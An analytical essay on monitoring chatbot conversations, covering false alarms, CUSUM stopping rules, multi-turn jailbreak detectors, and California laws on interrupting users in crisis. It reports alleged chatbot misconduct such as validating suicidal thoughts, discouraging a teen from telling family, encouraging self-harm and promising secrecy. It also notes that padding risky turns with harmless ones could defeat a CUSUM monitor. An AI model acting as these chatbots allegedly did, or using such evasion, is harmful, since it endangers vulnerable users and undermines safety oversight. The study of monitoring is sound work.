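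A higher false-alarm rate would make this much worse. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), a guard model wrongly flagged 4% of harmless prompts in one test and 9% in another. At 4%, it would wrongly stop about 40,000 of the million chats, and only 0.2% of its stops would be correct. The test prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower.

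Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what a stop involves. If a false alarm means someone has to reword a message, preventing one serious attack may justify 100 false alarms. If it means a ban or a visit from the police, an accuracy of 8% would usually be far too low. Overblocking is therefore a good argument against severe automatic penalties, but a weaker one against a brief check.

A second check, as in Anthropic's two-stage monitors, can remove many false alarms. Suppose the first check flags 90 harmful chats and about 1,000 harmless ones. If the second check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the system stops 81 harmful chats and about 50 harmless ones, so about 62% of the stops are correct. This result depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. The second check also lets through nine harmful chats that the first had flagged.

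When any safeguard can stop a chat by itself, the system misses fewer harmful chats but raises more false alarms, since one mistaken safeguard is enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured their seven safeguards individually and predicted that together they would refuse 60% of harmless prompts in tests designed to provoke such errors, but the actual figure was 83%. A provider that adds safeguards without measuring false alarms for the whole system could make its chatbot almost useless for some subjects.

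### Surveillance, weaker incentives and open-weight models

Privacy advocates can object that monitoring treats every user as a suspect. Part of the reply is that the provider's computers already process each message to answer it, so an automatic check that discards its score when it finds nothing harmful reveals little more to anyone.

This reply works less well for monitors that look for patterns over weeks, because the provider has to keep the conversations or notes about them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) nevertheless recommends that filters consider the conversation history. The monitors that best detect harm that develops slowly may also be the most intrusive. A provider can limit the intrusion by monitoring only for a few serious harms, telling users which ones, and deleting old records. The same technology could search for political opinions, so users also need some way to check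 that the provider keeps to its limits.

Another worry is that a good monitor gives the company less reason to improve the model. Suppose developers could cut the model's failures from 200 to 100 per 1,000 dangerous conversations. Without a monitor, this would stop 100 more conversations. With a monitor that misses 10% of the model's failures, it would stop only ten more, so the company might reasonably spend the money on something else.

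Providers can counter the incentive problem by publishing how the model performs without its outer controls, as Anthropic did when it tested Constitutional Classifiers. They can also use confirmed flags to find and correct the model's failures. The model's own behaviour still matters most for someone in distress, because a monitor that stops a bad reply cannot supply a kind and useful one. The incentive problem is real, but withholding outer controls to put pressure on developers would leave today's users without protection.

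Outer controls also don't apply to downloaded models. Blocking a conversation is much less useful when a widely available model gives the same help, but it still matters if switching takes effort or the other model is less capable.

This objection is weaker when the conversation is harming the user. Allan Brooks wasn't looking for a chatbot that would mislead him, and people in his position have little reason to install another model to avoid a safeguard. But frequent false alarms could give ordinary users a reason to switch to an unmonitored model, and some of them would then have no monitor when they needed one.

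## Stopping early or late

The calculations so far treated a stop as one decision about a whole conversation. A live monitor has to decide after every turn, before anyone knows how the chat will end. If the provider stops the invented chat at turn 21, it acts on one angry remark. If it waits until turn 59, it has much more evidence, but the model has already written the scene about tampering with a car.

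At each turn, the provider can compare the cost of stopping now with the cost of waiting for one more turn. Let π be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the chat is harmful. Let h be the harm the next turn would do in a harmful chat, and c the cost of stopping a harmless one. Even if the next turn were certain to settle the question, waiting would be worthwhile only when

πh < (1 − π)c.

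If π is 10%, the provider should wait only if h is less than nine times c. One more reply in a chat about weapons could easily do more harm than that, while one more flattering reply to a lonely user probably wouldn't. When to stop therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as the strength of the evidence.

### How false alarms add up

Under the simplest rule, the provider stops a chat the first time its score reaches a threshold. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, write the turn at which this happens as

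t̂ = min{t : p_t ≥ τ},

where p_t is the estimated probability that the conversation up to turn t is a jailbreak, and τ is the threshold.

If a monitor stops a chat the first time it flags a turn, every turn of a harmless chat carries some risk of a false stop. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless turns and its mistakes are independent. The chance of a false stop within n turns is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.5% after 5 turns, 2% after 20 and 18% after 200.

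Users also have more work to lose in long chats. Averaged over all harmless chats, including those that finish normally, users would lose about 0.2 turns of earlier conversation to false stops in a 20-turn chat and about 18 in a 200-turn chat, or about 85 times as much.

False alarms probably cluster in certain users. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger the monitor repeatedly, while most people never do. If 1% of users caused all the false alarms, at a rate of 10% per turn, the average across all users would still be 0.1% per turn. But after 200 turns the monitor would have stopped only about 1% of harmless chats, rather than the 18% expected if every user had the same rate. The service would be nearly unusable for that 1% of users, because 88% of their chats would end within 20 turns. The provider can't tell from the average rate alone whether false alarms are clustered or evenly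 spread.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a test in which the simple rule performed badly. When a detector scored each user message alone, it flagged at least one message in 51.22% of harmless conversations. When it also read the user's earlier messages, the figure fell to 21.95%, and it missed slightly fewer harmful conversations. A simpler classifier flagged every harmless conversation. The percentages fit a test with only 82 harmless conversations, so the detector's false alarms fell from 42 to 18.

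One solution is to set the threshold using whole conversations instead of single turns. *DreamGuard* (2026) does this for AI agents, basing the threshold on the highest score from each harmless run. A chat provider could collect 1,000 harmless chats and choose a threshold that only ten of them reach. About 1% of similar chats would then end by mistake, however many times the monitor checks each one. But a threshold based on 20-turn chats would be too low for 200-turn chats, which have more chances to produce a high score.

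### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

One weak warning sign shouldn't end a chat, but several close together might justify it. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, combines such signs into a running total. The total rises with each sign of trouble, falls when there is none, and never goes below zero. When it reaches a threshold, the test signals a stop.

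Suppose a monitor flags 2% of turns in harmless chats and 30% of turns in harmful ones. A flag is then 15 times as likely in a harmful chat, and the natural logarithm of 15 is 2.71, so each flag adds 2.71. An unflagged turn is slightly more likely in a harmless chat (98% against 70%), so it subtracts 0.34. If x_t is the amount for turn t, the total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t), with S_0 = 0.

The table follows one chat for ten turns.

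| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2.71 | 2.37 | 2.03 | 4.74 | 4.40 | 7.11 | 6.77 | 9.48 |

With a threshold of 5, the provider stops this chat at turn 8. With a threshold of 2, it would stop the chat at the first flag, on turn 3, and with a threshold of 8, at turn 10. The next table gives averages over many chats, assuming that flags are independent and that a harmful chat is harmful from its first turn.

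| Threshold | Average turns before a false stop in a harmless chat | Average turns before a stop in a harmful chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 3.3 |
| 5 | About 1,100 | 8.6 |
| 8 | About 32,000 | 14.4 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 makes false stops about 28 times rarer, but lets a harmful chat run roughly six turns longer. Clustered mistakes are a problem here too. With a threshold of 5, a novelist whose harmless turns trigger the monitor 10% of the time would reach a false stop after about 46 turns on average, rather than 1,100.

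The floor at zero prevents a long harmless opening from offsetting later flags. Without it, the man's first 20 turns about his letter would bring the total to −6.8, and reaching 5 would then take five flags in a row. With the floor, the total after turn 20 is zero, and two flags in a row are enough. If the monitor flags the threat at turn 21 and both requests for the address, at turns 27 and 29, the total reaches 6.09 and the chat ends before the car scene.

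But if the monitor accepts his explanation about court papers at turn 29, the total falls back to zero before he mentions the short story at turn 41, so the earlier threat no longer counts. Someone who understood the test could exploit this by adding about eight harmless turns after every risky one.

These flag rates are invented, and there is no public evidence that any provider ends chats this way. Statisticians have proved that CUSUM gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms, but the proof assumes known, stable flag rates. In a conversation, those rates may change as the user adapts.

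### How soon detectors react

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used CUSUM to detect jailbreaks before they succeed. Each conversation was run through Qwen2.5-7B, and the model's activations were turned into a risk score after every user message. The detector added up these scores and raised an alarm when the total reached a threshold.

The researchers measured the "lead", the number of exchanges (a message and its reply) from the alarm to the first harmful reply. If the alarm comes at the fourth exchange and the harmful reply at the fifth, the lead is 1. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three separate classifiers judged it so.

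On three sets of test conversations, the average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 exchanges, about enough to withhold the first harmful reply. Five other classifiers, which judged each exchange separately, had average leads between −0.07 and −0.89, so on average they flagged the harm after it had appeared.

Part of the lead came from a second step for uncertain cases. When the total was close to the threshold, the system simulated eight continuations with messages typical of an attack and eight with harmless ones. It raised the alarm early if the attack messages pushed the total up much further than the harmless ones did. Without this step, the lead on the main test set fell from 1.11 exchanges to 0.53.

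Removing CUSUM increased the lead to 1.49 exchanges but raised false alarms from 7.9% to 13.8%. Accumulating evidence delayed the alarm by about 0.4 exchanges on average but prevented more than 40% of the false alarms. This seems a good trade-off, although a 7.9% false alarm rate would still be far too high for ordinary traffic. The harmless test conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, which makes them harder to classify than most real chats. The main set averaged only about five exchanges per conversation, so the results provide little evidence about a chat as long as the man's.

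*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares ten monitors on 210 attack conversations, with a median of 7 turns, and 800 harmless ones. The researchers work for Highflame, which developed one of the monitors, also called DeepContext. The table shows five of the ten.

| Monitor | Share of attacks caught | Average turns to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 3.12 |
| DeepContext | 83% | 4.24 |
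| Google Cloud Model Armor | 54% | 4.56 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 6.09 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 8.00 |

Qwen3Guard was the fastest, but it missed almost two-thirds of the attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues think it mainly caught the obvious ones, which any monitor can detect early. A monitor's speed therefore means little unless we also know what share of attacks it caught. The averages also don't show whether the monitor flagged the conversation before the model gave a harmful answer. DeepContext seems to have flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations (3.5%), based on the published accuracy figures.

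Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested detectors on invented sessions of exactly eight exchanges, so that harmful sessions could not be identified by their length. One version flagged harmful sessions with an average of 1.83 exchanges left and wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless ones. Another flagged them earlier, with 3.65 exchanges left, but wrongly flagged 29.2% of harmless ones. The paper is inconsistent about whether it counts the exchanges left to the end of the session or to the start of the harmful pattern, so comparing the two versions is more useful than either count alone.

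When the researchers had a language model reword the sessions, the first version's false alarms rose from 0.8% to 42.5%, which suggests that this version had partly learned the original phrases. The second version's false alarms fell to 17.5%. A detector that seems early and accurate on one set of conversations may not be on another.

CUSUM can't make up for a monitor that misses the individual signs. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a CUSUM monitor raised an alarm in 829 of 6,000 test chats, although 2,526 ended in a successful attack. Settings that work for one model may also fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used CUSUM to look for gradual drift in conversations, harmful or not. With rules developed on GPT-4o-mini, CUSUM detected drift within 33 turns in 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one other model and 1 of 18 with another.

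### What a later stop gains

Waiting gives the monitor more evidence, and later messages are often more revealing. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined models' activations during attacks that escalate step by step. Harmful conversations were hard to distinguish from harmless ones in the early turns and easier in the middle and late turns, possibly because the requests became more explicit. Removing the earlier turns generally made harmful conversations harder to distinguish.

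Within a single reply, too, waiting longer before stopping brings fewer false alarms but more misses. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) varied how long a monitor waited before stopping a harmful reply. With the longest delay, the share of its stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies it caught fell from about 99% to 91%. The size of the effect across turns could be quite different.

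At the extreme, a provider could wait until a conversation is over before classifying it. When Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini complete transcripts, it separated harmful sessions from harmless ones perfectly. Classification at that point could support an account review or a warning in the next chat, but it can't prevent harm in the chat that has already ended.

Reading more of a conversation doesn't always help a monitor. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language-model monitors either the whole conversation or only the last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation, and three did worse. The researchers suggest that harmless early messages diluted the signs of an attack. Their finding seems to conflict with *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, where conversation history reduced false alarms. The results may differ because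 the monitors learned to use history differently, and a provider would have to test its own monitor.

Cutting the history short can also leave out important earlier turns. Hu and colleagues' detector reads at most the last 24 turns. In their tests on 14,038 conversations, it caught 92.1% of jailbreaks, and 95.9% of its flags were correct. But at turn 59 of the man's chat, it would read only from turn 36 onwards, so it would miss both the threat and the requests for the address.

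The order of events can help a monitor decide sooner. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for suspicious sequences across turns, and using order helped it catch more harmful conversations, both by the halfway point and by the end. In the man's chat, a threat followed by a request for an address is more worrying than the same messages in reverse. If the request came first, he might have wanted the address for a letter and become angry later.

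Timing can matter even when two chats look the same on average. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in ChatGPT's app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help at similar overall rates but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth of 20 exchanges. A monitor that scored only the average would miss a chat that began well and then went wrong, whereas a running total of problems would rise as they appeared.

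A late stop also ends a context in which the model has made many concessions. This benefit grows as the model drifts further, but it isn't a reason to wait, because the provider could have prevented much of the drift by acting earlier.

### What a later stop loses

For dangerous information, most of the damage is done when the model gives the answer. Once it has explained how to tamper with a car, stopping the chat can't take the explanation back. Stopping can still prevent follow-up questions, which matter if the first answer was incomplete or the user needs help when something goes wrong. But stopping one exchange before the explanation is far more useful than stopping one exchange after it, so SafeDream's small lead could be valuable.

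Persistent users benefit most from the early attempts. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites research by Yang and others that fits the chance of a successful jailbreak after k attempts to the curve

S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck),

where A is the highest success rate the attacker can approach, and B and c determine how quickly it gets there. Every attempt adds something, but less than the one before, which fits the early drop in safe replies that Salmani and Lewis measured. A monitor that needs 15 exchanges to become confident may therefore come too late to prevent most of this kind of harm.

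Harm from delusion or dependence builds up more slowly, so a late stop can still prevent a lot of it. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours, and even a stop after 100 hours would have spared him the other 200. But the longer the provider waits, the more the stop itself may hurt. A belief that someone has held for weeks may be harder to give up than one from yesterday, and attachment can deepen with each exchange, as it did with the Gemini and Grok models in the tests by Singh and colleagues.

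The monitor's running total restarts from zero in each new chat. With a threshold of 5 and the flag rates used above, a harmful user would get an average of 8.6 turns per chat before being stopped, so ten short chats could contain more harmful turns than one long chat. The provider could carry part of the total over to the next chat, but it would then be keeping a risk score on someone who may have done nothing wrong, such as a novelist whose earlier chats raised false alarms.

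### Acting early without ending the chat

A mild first response removes much of the conflict between stopping early and stopping late. A provider can act on weak evidence when a mistake delays the user by only a few seconds, and wait for strong evidence before stopping the conversation entirely.

Mishra and colleagues propose four steps. The provider first warns the user and asks what they are trying to do. It then adds obstacles, such as an extra confirmation or identity check. Next, it passes the conversation to a more cautious model or gives the current model stricter instructions. If the risk continues, it ends the session and keeps a record for review. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest reducing what the model can do as risk rises, for example by restricting its access to sensitive databases or requiring a person's approval. *DreamGuard* has separate thresholds for holding an agent's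 action and for blocking it.

The CUSUM example shows why this could work. Suppose the system asks a clarifying question when the total reaches 2, switches to a more cautious model at 5 and stops the chat at 8. In a harmless chat of 20 turns, the chance of at least one question is about 33%, the chance of a switch is below 2% and the chance of a stop is below 0.1%. In a harmful chat, the first question comes after 3.3 turns on average, about 11 turns before the stop. In practice, the figures for the later steps would change, because users respond to the earlier ones.

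A clarifying question can also produce evidence. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose can explain that she is checking a prescription, which may help the model give her a better answer. Attackers can invent an explanation, as the man does at turn 29, so the provider shouldn't reset the total just because the answer sounds reasonable. Mishra and colleagues recommend lifting restrictions only after a sustained period of low risk, which would also make it harder to cancel a warning with a few harmless messages. Salmani and Lewis call for safeguards that add up risk across turns and become stronger when harmful intent persists.

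Mild measures also have drawbacks. Showing a question in a third of harmless 20-turn chats would annoy many people, who might learn to dismiss it without reading it. Measures that users don't see, such as extra instructions to the model, avoid this problem but are open to the same objection as Fable 5's hidden safeguard.

None of these papers tested whether graded responses reduce harm. Mishra and colleagues measured detection and recommended responses without testing them, while Albrethsen and colleagues left adaptive restrictions to future research. The main argument for graded responses is that a mild response does little harm if it is made by mistake. That is a good reason to try them, but it doesn't show how many dangerous conversations they would change.

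In the man's chat, the threat at turn 21 would bring the total to 2.71, enough for the model to ask what he meant. If the monitor also flagged both requests for the address, a more cautious model would take over at turn 30. It would read the whole chat, including the threat, so it might refuse the car scene at turn 42 but still help with the letter. The chat would still be open at turn 51, when he writes that he hasn't slept for four days.

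## Whether to cut off a person in crisis, and what the law asks

Suppose the man in the invented chat writes after turn 51 that he no longer wants to be alive. If the provider's monitor assigns a high probability that he means it, a clarifying question is no longer enough. The provider has to decide whether he would be safer with the chat open or closed.

People who favour ending a conversation with someone in crisis argue that a chatbot cannot give crisis care and may make the person worse. Others argue that ending it could leave the person feeling abandoned by the only one they believe is on their side, just after telling it the hardest thing they had to say, and could cut off their most likely route to a helpline. Anthropic took this second view when it told Claude not to use its tool for ending conversations when someone may be at imminent risk. In 2026, California legislators considered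 a bill based on the first view.

### The PAUSE Act

Assembly Bill 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, would require providers to interrupt some conversations with people in crisis. It covers companion chatbots, which California law defines as chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. A chatbot can meet this definition even if its company doesn't market it as a companion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *AB 1988* (2026), lists ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of general-purpose models that can also be companion chatbots.

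The trigger is a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. The provider must judge this from context, not from keywords alone. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces the bill with its deleted passages, which show that Assembly Member Gail Pellerin first proposed a 20-minute pause. The chatbot would have acknowledged the user's distress and given helpline details, then paused if the user repeated or escalated the statement.

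The April 2026 version replaced the 20-minute pause with one that lasts until a human makes a decision. After the first statement, the chatbot has to warn the user that a second one within 72 hours will suspend the conversation, encourage them to seek human support, and display the contact details of the 988 crisis line. After a second statement, the pause starts immediately. It can end only when the provider's moderator has read the statement in context and recorded the reasons for a decision. The moderator may lift the pause, suspend or cancel the account, or notify contacts or the authorities.

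The Assembly passed the bill, but in June Pellerin cancelled three Senate hearings on it. The bill had apparently not become law by mid-September, when *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) called a different act California's second statute on companion chatbots.

### Whether a pause would help

Supporters of the bill think suicidal crises are often short. The bill's findings describe them as periods of acute distress and narrowed thinking rather than fixed intent, and cite unnamed crisis counselling research for the claim that timed pauses reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. The sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argues that timely human intervention can greatly reduce the risk, often within minutes. Organisations of family physicians and social service agencies also support the bill, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommends supporting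 it.

The sponsor's argument is about contact with a person, but a paused chat offers only a message and a phone number, and the user still has to call. Someone who calls may well benefit, but someone who doesn't is left alone with a paused chat. The committee's analysis cites much research on how chatbots harm people, but no study that tested a pause on chatbot users.

According to the findings, most contacts with crisis lines are brief and focus on calming the caller and connecting them with support. This suggests that a short conversation can be enough, but it doesn't apply well to an automatic stop, which comes right after the disclosure, before anyone has calmed the person.

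The benefit of stopping a chat also depends on what the chatbot would have written next. In the logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after just over half of suicidal messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about one in ten. If the provider had stopped every one of those chats, it would have prevented the harmful replies but also lost the helpful ones. Displaying a helpline number when a chat is stopped makes up for part of that loss because every user gets a referral, but it can't respond to what the person has said.

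GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, and the balance could be very different for a newer model. The case for stopping these conversations weakens as models get better at handling them. A provider could also use an output monitor to replace only the bad replies with a referral, which would let the user keep the rest of the conversation. The monitor would have to recognise encouragement of self-harm, even when it sounds affectionate, and such a monitor may be hard to build.

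### What an abrupt ending takes away

*Governing Artificial Intimacy*, a 2026 paper that the committee quotes, lists what people get from companion chatbots: comfort, constant availability and conversation without fear of judgement. For most users the chatbot complements human relationships, but some turn to it when they are ill, bereaved or have few people to talk to. These users have the most to lose from being cut off, and perhaps also from continuing, since the paper warns that reliance on a chatbot can crowd out human relationships.

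There is little direct evidence about how abrupt endings affect people. GPT-4o's users complained about switches between models, which shows that a sudden change can upset people a great deal. But those users lost a familiar manner, not the whole conversation, and most were presumably not in crisis. Their anger is a reason to expect some distress after a stop, but it doesn't show how often that distress would be dangerous.

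In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when the chat stays open. They built simulated users from 298 existing dialogues about ethically difficult situations. Each user moved through five stages, from mild detachment through blame and frustration to a refusal to take responsibility. The chatbots generally stayed safe and polite, but they sometimes repeated themselves, moralised rigidly or relaxed their boundaries, and were more likely to do so as the conversation became more emotional.

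The study partly supports both sides. Keeping the chat open exposes the user to replies that get worse as the crisis deepens, while a rigid response can damage the rapport that might have led the user to accept help. Deng and colleagues recommend adjusting empathy and responsibility together. Their simulated users were mostly resisting moral responsibility, which is a different problem from suicidal despair.

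A warning before the stop softens the shock, but it can also discourage the person from mentioning suicide again. Under the PAUSE Act, the man would learn after his first statement that a second would suspend the chat. If he values the chat, he might then say he is feeling better, or move to another company's chatbot. The bill forbids providers to describe the pause as a punishment, but someone who confides only in the chatbot may still feel punished for being honest.

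### A reviewer is not a counsellor

Under the PAUSE Act, a human moderator reads the statement and decides what the provider's policy requires. The bill doesn't require the moderator to talk to the user or have clinical training, and it sets no deadline for the review.

| What happens to the chat | What the person gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It ends with no further help | Nothing | He has to find help alone |
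| It ends with a helpline number | A route to help | He has to use it |
| It pauses until a moderator has read it | A number, then a decision about the chat or account | The wait may be long |
| It stays open with a direct link to a helpline | The chatbot and a quick route to a counsellor | The chatbot may undermine the referral |
| A trained person takes over the chat | A human reply in the same place | Expensive, and hard to staff at night |

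The last option avoids most of the objections to ending a chat, because the chatbot stops replying only when someone else is there to answer. It also requires the most from the provider. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal intent implies 1.5 million people a week. If a third of them made a second statement within 72 hours, about 50 chats a minute would pause. At ten minutes each, reading those chats would take 500 people on duty at all times, and talking with each person would take longer. A Californian law would apply to a small part of this total, but the number of staff needed per chat would be the same.

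If reviewers fall behind, a pause meant to last minutes lasts hours or days. With the original 20-minute pause, everyone knew when it would end and no employee had to read anything, but it would have ended whether or not the person was safe. A compromise would be to let the chat resume with a more cautious model after a fixed time if no reviewer has become available.

CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. CCIA (2026) objected to the human review because people discuss sensitive subjects with chatbots, and argued that the prescribed wording would stop providers from adapting as clinical practice changes. It wanted the state to set safety outcomes and let companies choose the procedure. Its members would bear the costs of the bill, but the objection to fixed wording is fair because so little is known about which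 wording works. But outcomes are hard to enforce, because a provider rarely learns what happened to someone after the chat.

CCIA also warned that the definition could catch speech by people who are not in crisis. Requiring two statements helps with this. If a monitor wrongly flags each harmless message with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of a false pause in n messages is

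1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − nf(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of messages and harmless users each send 100 messages in 72 hours, about 9.5% of them would get a warning but only 0.5% a pause. The rule protects people much less when their subject keeps setting off the monitor. If each message from a novelist writing about suicide had a 5% chance of being flagged, she would have a 96% chance of a pause.

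The bill also treats danger to others the same way as danger to oneself. If a monitor counted the man's threat at turn 21 as a crisis expression, he would get a message about feeling less alone and the number of a suicide line. That might help him, but it would do little to protect the supervisor. A moderator's later decision matters more in such a case, because the moderator can contact the authorities.

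### What the lawsuits allege

Much of the pressure for these laws comes from bereaved families. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adds that over several months ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family.

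These are allegations, not court findings. OpenAI publicly supported the California law that legislators named after him, but that is not an admission that the lawsuit's claims are true.

If the claims are accurate, one pause would probably have helped little, because the conversations went on for months. Repeated intervention or contact with his parents might have helped more. The alleged advice against talking to his family is especially serious because it could keep the people best placed to help from learning of the danger.

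Two other cases in the committee's list, both from a press release by lawyers for the families, give a stronger reason to end the conversation. A 23-year-old man in Texas allegedly talked with ChatGPT for four hours on the day of his death in July 2025, and it allegedly encouraged him. A 26-year-old in Florida allegedly told ChatGPT that his preparations were complete, and nobody alerted the authorities. In both accounts the danger was explicit and immediate. Ending the Texas chat early would have spared the man hours of encouragement but still left him alone, so the argument for bringing in another person is stronger than the argument for only ending the chat.

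The list cannot show how often ending a chat would help. It contains cases that ended badly while the chat stayed open, and nobody compiles a similar list of people who felt better after talking to a chatbot, or who came to harm after one cut them off. Some cases will also never produce a ruling. The family of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become intensely dependent on a Character.AI chatbot, settled their lawsuit in January 2026, and a settlement doesn't decide whether the allegations were true.

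The opposite extreme from an automatic stop is a company not wanting to intervene at all. When a podcast host reported that his chatbot from Nomi AI had told him to kill himself, a representative replied that the company did not want to "censor" the chatbot. Few people on either side of the dispute would defend that, since those who favor keeping the chat open want the person to be able to get help.

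### What SB 243 requires

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). A provider must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, or it may not let its companion chatbot engage with users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line, and the provider must publish details of the protocol.

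The law therefore bars a provider that has no protocol from running its service at all. It neither requires nor forbids ending a particular chat, though a provider that closed a chat after a suicidal message without giving a referral would seem to break the law.

The provider must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. A user may mention self-harm in the first ten minutes, well before a three-hour reminder, so the referral duty matters more in a crisis.

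From July 2027, providers must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This will give the public a count it has lacked, but the count won't measure success, because a high number could mean that many users are in crisis, that the monitor is sensitive or that it raises many false alarms. The report must also describe any protocols that prohibit the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation. A cautious company might take this as encouragement to have the chatbot say as little as possible, which could feel to the user much like being cut off.

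A person whom a violation injures can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### What Adam's Law adds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It replaces SB 243's special rules for minors with far more detailed ones. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text, a provider that admits children must give them timely support within the service and a clear referral to a crisis line. If it determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

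- notify the parent, if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the notice would not risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so;
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline.

The exception for serious harm suits a case like the invented teenager with an abusive father in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. The provider could connect her to a helpline instead of notifying a parent. But it first has to know about the abuse, which depends on what she has written and whether the monitor took it into account. The law also requires providers to tell children with linked accounts that the provider may notify a parent, so a chatbot that promised secrecy, as ChatGPT did in one of those tests, would contradict that notice.

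Because the provider can choose between the two actions, Adam's Law doesn't guarantee that a parent will hear about an imminent threat. The duty is stricter if the provider knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must then notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, and it may not delete the account during that time.

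The table compares the two laws with the PAUSE Act.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | PAUSE Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Children | All users |
| Referral to a crisis service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Break reminder | Every three hours for known minors | Yes, with no interval set | No |
| Alert to a parent or other person | No | Parent, or a direct helpline connection instead | Left to the provider's policy |
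| Human review of the chat | No | No | Before the pause can end |
| Stop because of a crisis | No | No | After a second statement in 72 hours |

None of the three requires a trained person to take over the conversation. Adam's Law would do little for the man in the invented chat, since he is an adult. SB 243 would entitle him to a referral once he wrote that he no longer wanted to be alive, but not for going four days without sleep.

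The law's reach also depends on how it defines a companion chatbot. The California Broadband & Video Association, which opposed the PAUSE Act as written, asked legislators to adopt a narrower definition modelled on New York's companion law. That definition would cover software that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A general-purpose chatbot that never asks such questions could fall outside it, even if a user confides in it every night. The Californian definition better fits the cases in the committee's list, most of which involve ChatGPT.

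Adam's Law seems to leave California without a rule requiring break reminders for minors in the first half of 2027. The law deletes the three-hour reminder when it takes effect on 1 January, but most of its new duties do not begin until 1 July. The general duty to refer people in crisis continues during that time.

### A time limit that can fall in a crisis

Adam's Law requires time limits for children, but it does not require providers to cut off a child in crisis. By default, a child can spend no more than one hour in a continuous session and two hours a day with a provider's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these limits, and they stay in place if the child has no linked parent account.

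The provision has no exception for a crisis. A 15-year-old might take 55 minutes to bring up self-harm, and the session would end five minutes later. Unless the provider has planned for this, she would be cut off abruptly, as critics of automatic stops fear, without anyone having judged that it would help her. If she had used her two hours, she couldn't return until the next day.

The limits may also apply to some adults. A provider that doesn't determine its users' ages has to apply the children's protections to everyone, and can change the default limits only for people it actually knows are not children. Eichen and Leong expect many providers to learn users' ages from a signal the phone's operating system sends to apps. Chatbots used in a web browser will need another method, and a user's own statement of age is unlikely to be enough.

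The legislators had reason to set firm limits because other parts of the law treat long conversation histories as a safety risk. The law requires memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, and for users aged 16 and over it allows this memory only with controls against the "degradation" of safety measures, such as limits on multi-turn conversations. It doesn't count information needed for a child's safety as memory, so a provider may still carry a warning sign from one chat into the next.

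A provider can meet both the time limit and the duty to give timely support. It could end the ordinary conversation after an hour but leave the helpline connection on the screen, with a short message that responds to what the child has just disclosed. It could also check for signs of crisis a few minutes before the limit, so that a referral comes while the child can still reply. From 2029, large providers will have to submit to independent audits, and the auditors must describe how each provider tested whether its safeguards work. Providers would do well to test what happens to children who reach the limit in the middle of a crisis.
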